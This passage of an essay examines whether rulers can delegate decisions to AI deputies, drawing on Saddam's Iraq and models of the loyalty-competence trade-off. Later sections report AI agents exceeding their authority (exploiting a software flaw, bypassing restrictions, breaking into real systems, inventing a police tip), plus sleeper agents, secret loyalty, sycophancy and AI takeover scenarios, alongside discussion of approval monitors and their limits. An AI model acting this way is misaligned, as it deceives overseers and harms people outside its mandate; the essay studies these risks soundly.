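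These measures made the army slow. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, each level of command tended to refer decisions upwards until they reached Saddam and a small staff in Baghdad, who lacked the communications and expertise to handle them. Saddam even set a rule that troops could retreat only if the enemy outnumbered them by a particular ratio. Commanders hid losses because they feared execution, so they did not get reinforcements. Senior officers later said they often learned of events faster from the news media than from their own commanders at the front.

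In February 1986, Iranian troops crossed a river at night and captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq. Iraq responded late, largely because local commanders lacked either the initiative or the permission to organise a defence as soon as they saw the attack. They also failed to report how serious it was. At the town of Mehran that year, Iraqi ground troops could not get air support in time.

These defeats helped Saddam's generals persuade him to change course. In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, they argued that he could not run a campaign lasting several weeks from his palace. Saddam enlarged the Republican Guard to more than two dozen brigades, promoted more officers for ability and let the troops rehearse on full-size copies of Iranian positions. He also gave field commanders more authority and reduced the power of the political officers who watched them.

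In April 1988 Iraq recaptured Faw in about 35 hours. Some troops landed from the sea while others advanced by land from two directions, with artillery and air support when they needed it. Talmadge finds that Iraqi forces had not managed such an operation before, and that they could move quickly partly because decisions no longer had to go through Baghdad.

The recapture doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looser command. Promotions, training and information also improved at about the same time. Iraq attacked with about 100,000 soldiers against at most 15,000 and used nerve gas, and Iran was running short of recruits. But Iraq had also had more firepower in earlier battles, and sometimes more troops, and had failed to coordinate them. South Vietnam offers some supporting evidence. Its 1st Division, whose leaders the government chose and treated differently, fought about as well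 as North Vietnamese units, while most of the South's army, with similar soldiers and equipment, did not.

Saddam also stayed involved. He planned the attack on Faw with six senior officers and continued to follow the Guard's training closely. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack, whose work Talmadge cites, considers the attacks of 1988 heavily scripted and gives most of the credit to better planning by the general staff. On his account, the generals passed little of the authority Saddam gave them down to their captains. Talmadge also notes that Hitler and Israel's David Ben-Gurion exerted intense personal control over their officers and still had effective armies. So a ruler's involvement need not ruin an army, and which decisions the ruler keeps seems to matter more.

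While Saddam delegated authority, he also created a new Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad. After the war with Iran, he removed much of the leadership that had won it. Talmadge's *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013) argues that he delegated when Iran seemed more dangerous than his own officers and went back to coup-proofing when it no longer did. Iraq's army was ineffective again in the wars of 1991 and 2003.

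### Why a threatened ruler avoids able deputies

Economists call the general form of Saddam's problem the *loyalty–competence trade-off*. In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin argue that capable deputies are more dangerous because they can better judge which plots are likely to succeed. A weak ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre deputy. Threats of punishment help only up to a point, since an overthrown ruler can't punish anyone.

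Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) models a ruler who faces a challenger but doesn't know whether the challenger is strong enough to win. The ruler can make a large sacrifice for safety, such as bringing a brigade back from the border to guard the capital, or do nothing, which is fatal if the challenger is strong. A deputy investigates and reports to the ruler, and the deputy's competence, θ, is the probability of getting the answer right.

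A deputy who finds that the ruler is in danger can say so and collect a wage *w*. Or the deputy can lie and say that all is well. If the ruler then falls, the challenger pays the deputy a reward *R*. If the deputy was mistaken about the danger, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment π. Let *q* be the probability that the ruler really is vulnerable. The deputy betrays the ruler if

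*R* > *w* + ((1 − *q*) × (1 − θ)) / (*q* × θ) × (*w* + π).

The fraction is the chance that the alarm is false divided by the chance that it is real. For a very able deputy it is close to zero, because a false alarm is unlikely. The fear of punishment then almost disappears, and a reward slightly larger than the wage is enough.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. Suppose also that the challenger's reward averages 5, with small rewards more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The formulas then give these results:

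| Deputy's accuracy | Reward needed for betrayal | Chance that the ruler falls | How often the ruler takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 | 8% | 44% |
| 80% | 11 | 6% | 28% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 8% | 17% |
| 99% | 1.4 | 15% | 5% |

The 60% deputy rarely betrays the ruler but often misses real danger, while the 99% deputy hardly ever misses it but will hide it for a small reward. If losing power is three times as bad for the ruler as taking the precaution, the best of the four is the 90% deputy, who avoids many needless precautions. If it is ten times as bad, perhaps because the next ruler would execute the loser, the best is the 80% deputy. A leader who can retire safely after losing an election has less to fear and can risk appointing abler deputies.

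Egorov and Sonin add that repression makes the trade-off worse over time. A ruler who has killed opponents can expect to be killed after losing power, so he picks less able deputies and policy deteriorates. They see this pattern in Vladimir Putin's growing reliance on old associates and former bodyguards before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That example illustrates the model but can't test it, since Putin's decision to invade could have had other causes.

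They also cite several studies that found the trade-off between loyalty and competence in practice. Daniel Mattingly (2024) used records of Chinese military appointments and found that leaders favoured loyal officers when they faced domestic threats and more competent ones when they faced foreign threats. Saddam's appointments followed a similar pattern. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that economic growth helped Chinese provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they had personal ties to a top leader. This suggests that rulers don't always give up competence, and may look for it among people they already trust.

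Egorov and Sonin describe another solution, from McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in which the ruler appoints the most competent general but provides too little money for a coup. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes unfinished work in which the deputy may seize power personally instead of helping a challenger. In that model, a ruler who would probably lose such a contest goes without a regular deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, but a very able ruler can risk a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. The historical cases illustrate the theory's three outcomes but don't test it.

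None of these models predicts how much competence a particular ruler will sacrifice. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the original vizier paper's two authors calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

### Would AI make deputies more or less dangerous?

The argument that AI could free a ruler from needing other people also applies to the ruler's deputies. A general who wants to seize the capital today has to recruit other officers, and any of them may talk. If each accomplice has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, a plot with twenty accomplices has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a plot with two has a 90% chance. A deputy who could give orders directly to thousands of armed machines might need only two. This argument is based on incentives, since no deputy has yet taken over a country this way.

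How dangerous such a deputy is depends on what the job allows. A deputy who can only approve or refuse requests can't order the machines to attack the palace, but could approve a disloyal request or block the ruler's defence. A ruler could also cap the number of machines that one deputy may release, or require two deputies to agree to any movement near the capital. A deputy under such a cap resembles McMahon and Slantchev's underfunded general and has a similar weakness, because too few machines for a coup may also be too few to stop an invasion.

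Software can record a deputy's decisions in more detail than an informer could. Besanson built a program that reads a log of an AI agent's actions, without access to the AI model, and checks which rules applied to each action, whether the system enforced them, and whose authority the action relied on. Besanson's test on simulated purchases is evidence that such checks can work on a complete and accurate log, but it doesn't show that they would expose a disloyal minister. The log would record that the minister approved moving a guard unit, but might not record the reason.

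In Egorov and Sonin's model, a record that the ruler reads only afterwards does little to deter a deputy who expects the ruler to fall. The record helps more if it reveals a plot early enough for the ruler to dismiss the deputy. But someone has to read it, and 100 requests an hour produce 2,400 entries a day. If the ruler gives that job to a security chief, the chief becomes a powerful deputy too.

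Close monitoring can also make deputies less honest. Saddam had his officers watched, and they hid bad news for fear of punishment. Machines that report their own losses could avoid that problem, because a commander would no longer be the only source of such news. But a deputy who expects punishment for every mistake might still refuse reasonable requests, since a refusal is easier to defend than an approval that goes wrong.

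AI might make deputies easier to replace. Saddam's frequent changes of commander damaged Iraqi units because officers and soldiers need time to learn to work together. Machines don't need time to build trust in a new approver, and a good record of past cases would help that person get started. A ruler could then rotate deputies every few months with less damage than Saddam caused. This is plausible but untested, and rotation would still lose any local knowledge that deputies hadn't recorded.

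In the model, AI advice that makes a loyal but mediocre deputy more competent can also make betrayal more attractive, because a deputy who can judge more reliably when the ruler is in danger can also judge when betrayal is likely to succeed. In the example above, raising a deputy's accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the reward needed for betrayal from 28 to 5.4. The ruler could avoid this by getting the same warning directly from the AI, so that the deputy could not conceal it, but would then have to trust the AI to report the danger truthfully.

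## Can AI systems approve on the ruler's behalf?

If an AI system can do a human deputy's job, a ruler does not have to choose between fixed rules and human deputies. An AI deputy could decide cases that no rule settles, nearly as fast as other machines send them. If it took five seconds per request, a million requests a day would keep 58 copies fully busy, or 73 at 80% load. Human deputies who take two minutes per request would need about 5,200 people on duty. The AI copies would not tire, and the ruler could add more in a crisis without recruiting anyone.

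They might also be more loyal than people, if developers can give them the unwavering loyalty to one person that Forethought thinks possible.

An AI deputy could take one of three forms, and a real system might combine them:

| Design | What the AI does | What the ruler still decides | What the ruler can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Sorts and summarises requests and passes on a few | The requests it passes on | The files behind a summary, and a sample of what it held back |
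| Predictor | Answers each request as it expects the ruler would | Cases it refers upwards, and corrections | Whether its answers match the ruler's own on a sample |
| Commander | Receives an aim, makes a plan and directs other systems | The aim, the limits and when to stop | The results, and a record of its orders |

### A filter that reads everything first

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive overnight and a filter passes 60 to the ruler with short summaries. The ruler has time to think about all 60, but the filter selected them and wrote the summaries.

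*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recounts how China's Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself. No emperor could get through the paperwork alone, so a body of secretaries came to filter it, reading each document and attaching a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, or write a different one. But rejecting a draft meant working out the case from scratch, so the draft usually became the decision.

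Control over the order in which a ruler sees reports could matter as much as control over their wording. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted to get military orders to the provinces faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to put some reports ahead of others. If a report of famine reached the emperor only after he had approved a military campaign, it played no part in his decision, even though nobody had forged a document.

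Niu argues that AI systems which search, rank and draft for officials can gain power in the same way, without any plan to do so. Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu suggests that such governments handle failures internally before the public sees them. The same pattern would appear if they had fewer failures, so the statistics are weaker evidence for the argument than the history is.

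A ruler can check a filter by reading some of the requests it withheld. If 1% of the 9,940 withheld requests deserved the ruler's attention, a random sample of 60 would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would take two hours at two minutes per request. A system other than the filter has to draw the sample, because otherwise the filter still controls what the ruler reads.

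### A model of the ruler's judgement

An AI system that predicts whether the ruler would approve an action can act without waiting for the ruler's answer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general version of this design, which he called an *approval-directed agent*. *Abstract approval-direction* defines it as an agent that picks the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection".

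*Approval directed agents* contrasts approval-directed systems with machines that pursue their own goals and might come to shape the future as much as people do. Suppose a ruler tells a goal-directed system to minimise money laundering. It might freeze every account in the country, since no one can launder money without one. An approval-directed system would reject that plan if it correctly predicted that the ruler would disapprove. The ruler doesn't have to list every forbidden method in advance, as the author of a standing rule would.

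Predicting what the ruler would approve "upon reflection" may also give the predictor an advantage over the real ruler. By the two-hundredth request, a tired ruler may approve something that he or she would refuse after an hour's thought. A good predictor would give the answer the ruler would have reached after that hour.

But someone has to define both "reflection" and "the operator", as *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges. A ruler's answer might depend on which adviser spoke last. If the ruler has a stroke, or two people claim the office, the system needs a way to determine whose approval counts. In a state, whoever defines "the operator" therefore helps to settle the succession.

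In principle, approval-directed agents would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* restates this idea but warns that it "sounds much simpler than it is", and expresses scepticism about the training methods that Christiano's programme relied on. Developers can train a system on the approval a ruler actually gives, which may differ from the approval the ruler would give with all the facts. The system may then learn to make its actions look good.

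Niu illustrates the danger with Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and the rest came to fear him. Language models have a milder form of this problem, called *sycophancy*. People's ratings shape the models' training, so the models tend to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. A ruler who gives unwelcome answers low ratings could end up with an AI deputy that predicts the ruler's moods very well but rarely reports bad news, such as a famine.

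The ruler can test a predictor by deciding some cases before seeing its answers. Suppose the ruler does this each day for 240 requests chosen at random from a million. If the predictor disagrees with the ruler 1% of the time, the ruler has a 91% chance of finding a disagreement on the first day. If it disagrees 0.1% of the time, which still means 1,000 unwanted answers a day, the chance is 21%.

After a year without a single disagreement in 87,600 cases, the ruler could be 95% confident that the disagreement rate was below about 34 per million requests. That is a much better record than any minister could show. However, checking those cases would take all of the ruler's reviewing time, and the result would describe the predictor's behaviour only in the conditions of that year.

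### A commander that receives an aim

An AI commander makes plans and gives orders as well as approving actions, which puts it in the role of a subordinate under mission command. The ruler might tell it to keep fuel flowing to a border province until March without using force. The AI would then plan the convoys, give orders to other machines and change the plan when a bridge closed.

Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, has tried delegating decisions to AI on a small scale at home. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), he describes dozens of AI agents that run on computers in his basement and look for underpriced AI hardware to buy. They follow his stated intent day and night, even when nobody can reach him. He says he failed at giving them intent before he learned how. This is one hobbyist's account, and his mistakes cost only his own money.

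Nichols wants the Pentagon to test the idea with units of ten people each, in which AI agents do the rest of the work. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record every order and count how many no human wrote. A ruler would need a similar record, because an AI commander may create more agents and give them tasks the ruler never saw.

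Each step in such a chain can also make an order look more authorised than it is. Anthropic found that when its coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so the task looks fully approved. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, when software can still compare it with the user's request. In a government, a machine ordered to close a road might be unable to check whether the order originated with the ruler or the AI commander.

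Autocrats who distrust their human officers may find this design attractive. Nichols writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts, but gives no details of the tests.

### Why AI may favour central control

Economists have a general reason to expect control to move towards the centre. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and no single mind can gather it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens his case by turning local knowledge into records that can be sent elsewhere and by letting the centre process far more of them. The official in the border province knew that a company's large September payments were for seasonal fruit, but a system in the capital trained on past payments could find the same pattern.

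Their model has *N* local managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of their operations. Coordinating those operations multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager working alone gets a fraction α of the value that the same effort would produce with its help. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more value than local ownership when

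λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

Suppose a country has 100 provinces and a governor working alone can achieve half as much (α = 0.5). If the capital can keep track of five provinces, central control is sure to win if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 30. If AI lets the capital keep track of all 100, that threshold drops to about 1.5. Central control can also win below these thresholds, but it isn't guaranteed to.

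Some shops used computers to direct routine work long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions from a central computer system on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that still favour local decisions:

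- Machines may miss what a person on the spot can sense, such as a negotiator's hesitation, and they do worse on rare cases with little data.
- Messages take time and links fail, so a drone that has milliseconds to react can't wait for the capital.
- No plan covers every event, so even machines may need some freedom to respond to surprises.
- Laws may require a human decision, and people may insist on one, for example when a judge passes sentence.

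They expect the first of these to matter less as AI improves. They also note that the centre can send its own knowledge outwards. A ruler could put a copy of the predictor on every drone, and each drone would then decide locally as the model predicts the ruler would.

The theory is about companies, whereas a ruler also cares about staying in power. More importantly, *K* measures how much headquarters as a whole can process, rather than how much its head can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, and AI does not change that. If the capital starts to run all 100 provinces, the AI deputy makes most of the decisions the governors used to make.

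### Software that already approves

Claude Code, a coding tool, already has an auto mode in which a second AI model approves or refuses the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. As Anthropic explains, a fast check first flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check reasons about the flagged actions. The approving model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision.

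OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that reviews any action outside a restricted workspace. The two companies measured how often their systems let dangerous actions through and how often they refused acceptable ones:

| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions refused |
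|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast check alone | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic, both checks | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% of the same actions |
| OpenAI | 9.7% of invented cases of overreach | 0.9% of requests from real use |

Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. Its 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the two companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show which system is better.

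In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an AI approver called auto mode blocked 89.0% of them, while human testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Unlike the testers, auto mode did as well late in a session as early on.

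Ambiguous commands are harder to judge than the planted ones, which were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test of auto mode on tasks that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded that permission and refused many acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's figures.

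When auto mode lets a dangerous action through, it has usually classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user authorised it. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. A ruler's orders are often vaguer. An order to "secure the capital" might or might not cover arresting the mayor, so an AI deputy could correctly classify the arrest as serious and still be wrong about whether the ruler had approved it.

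Suppose 1,000 of a government's million daily actions are dangerous, and an AI deputy performs as well as auto mode did with Anthropic's staff. The deputy would stop 830 of the dangerous actions, let 170 through, and also stop about 4,000 harmless ones. A ruler who reviewed 240 random actions a day would see a dangerous one about once every four days. The AI deputy would be far safer than that ruler, but 170 dangerous mistakes a day could still put a state in serious trouble.

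An AI deputy could reduce a million requests a day to roughly what one person can read. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by a coding agent inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in its restricted workspace without review. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent then found a safer way forward in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in three. At the same rate, a million actions a day would leave a ruler with 300 questions, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. A government's actions would probably raise more questions than a programmer's.

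Neither company treats its system as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving some actions, and they say the reviewer can't protect against an AI system that deliberately hides its aims.

### Able systems that exceeded their authority

An AI system can overstep its authority while trying to do what someone asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

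IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a small Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It seems only to have been completing a task on a web page, whereas a human deputy who invented a witness statement would probably have a motive.

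More serious incidents came to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them real access. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task.

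These incidents show that a ruler needs more than loyalty from an AI deputy, because a deputy trying to help the ruler succeed may still exceed its permissions. They do not measure how often an AI deputy would fail, since the agents involved were carrying out tasks rather than approving them.

The investigation also shows how hard it is to check a record of this size. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set that included the fourth incident. Staff found the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person spending two minutes on each flagged transcript, ten hours a day, would have needed 84 years to read them all. The wider search found no other incident as serious,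 but the reviewer belonged to the same family of models as the systems under review.

### Can a ruler tell whether the deputy is loyal?

Random sampling can find common errors but will probably miss a rare betrayal. Suppose a deputy answers a million requests correctly every day for two years and then approves one order that opens the palace gates to a rival. A random sample of 240 of that day's requests has a 0.024% chance of including that order, and even then the ruler may read it too late. Reviewing every order that affects the ruler's security would work better, if the ruler can say in advance which orders those are.

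An AI system could appear to serve the state while advancing someone else's interests, a danger Forethought calls *secret loyalty*. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears, and Nichols notes that the hidden behaviour in Anthropic's version survived safety training. These deliberate demonstrations show that such a system is possible and that ordinary training may not remove the problem, but they don't show how likely a ruler is to receive one.

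Forethought's remedy is to audit the model, its training data and its training code. A ruler can examine the internal workings of an AI deputy but not those of a minister, though it is uncertain how much this would reveal. Forethought expects detection to be very difficult if the developer is far ahead of its inspectors.

The ruler also depends on whoever builds and maintains the deputy. A ruler who replaces 5,200 human approvers with software from 50 engineers has fewer people to fear, but each of the 50 could affect every decision. The ruler could replace the engineers with AI as well, but in Forethought's account, one generation of secretly loyal systems could build the next and pass that loyalty down to systems that no human had designed. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can change or withdraw the model. Nichols says agents of this kind answer both to the unit that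 uses them and to the vendor, "but only one can be the commander". He thinks military units should control their own models.

Developers might not offer AI that is completely loyal to one person either. Forethought expects pressure to make government AI follow the law and recommends that developers train it to refuse to help with a coup. An elected leader who stays within the law might hardly notice these limits, but an autocrat who replaced human deputies with such AI would still have deputies that could refuse an order.

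### Many copies, one mistake

Copying makes AI deputies easy to add, but every copy has the same flaws. If five people each have a 10% chance of misjudging a request, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong 0.9% of the time. Five identical copies given the same information will tend to make the same mistake, so the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. Nichols draws a contrast with soldiers, since one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others the way one agent's flaw can. Copying also makes repairs easier, because correcting one model can fix every copy.

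The usual reply is to use systems from different developers, which Forethought recommends for military AI. Suppose two such systems each answer 1% of requests wrongly and their errors are independent. Out of a million requests a day, both will be wrong on only 100, but they will disagree on about 19,800, more than 80 times what the ruler can comfortably review. A third system could settle the disagreements by majority vote, leaving about 300 wrong answers a day. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because developers use similar data and methods, so their systems are likely to share some errors.

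Using several systems also makes it harder for any one of them to control what the ruler knows. A second filter could search the same 10,000 requests and pick its own 60, and the ruler could ask why the lists differ.

### The power behind the ruler

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that autocrats are especially vulnerable to their own AI. A system could gain power in an autocracy by manipulating just one person, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past courts, a parliament and a press. Harari compares this to the case of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him.

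Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law had warned him. If that account is right, Tiberius was saved by a source of information that Sejanus did not control and another officer ready to take over the guard. A ruler with an AI deputy would also need both.

AI systems might also pretend to share a ruler's aims while using him to pursue their own. Forethought considers a case in which someone seizes a state with the help of such systems. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. This scenario involves far more capable and more deceptive systems than the coding tools above, so those tools' error rates are little evidence for or against it.

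The last protection is revocation. A ruler can give an AI deputy permissions that expire unless the ruler renews them, and can keep the means to enforce a withdrawal outside the deputy's control. Anthropic similarly cut live web access for internal evaluations after the incidents it reported in October (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This was easy because Anthropic controlled the connection and could keep working without it.

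A government that had run on an AI deputy for ten years might find it much harder to switch the deputy off. The ruler could answer only 240 of the million requests that would arrive that day. Unless another system or enough trained people were ready to take over, the ruler might leave a suspect deputy running rather than have no government at all.

### If the deputy is both able and loyal

If all these problems are solved, so that the AI deputy always understands the request and acts on the ruler's preferences, the ruler no longer needs human deputies to clear the queue. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruler gets the full value of his or her favourite option without reading anything. The evidence so far does not rule this out, and current systems already outperform inattentive people at spotting obvious dangers.

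The ruler would still not be deciding in real time. If an AI deputy approves an air strike while the ruler is asleep, the ruler learns of it too late to stop it. Agreeing with the strike afterwards shows only that the deputy predicted the ruler's decision well. The ruler also remains answerable for the strike because, as Nichols points out, a commander can withdraw an AI agent but can't punish it.

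On some questions the ruler has no view for the deputy to predict. For example, a neighbouring state might collapse while the ruler is asleep, sending a million refugees to the border. A ruler who had never considered this might open the border if a doctor advised them first, or close it if a general did. Even a perfectly loyal deputy would have to choose which of these decisions to treat as the ruler's own. It could instead leave the border as it is and refer the question to the ruler, but then the refugees would have to wait until the ruler woke up.
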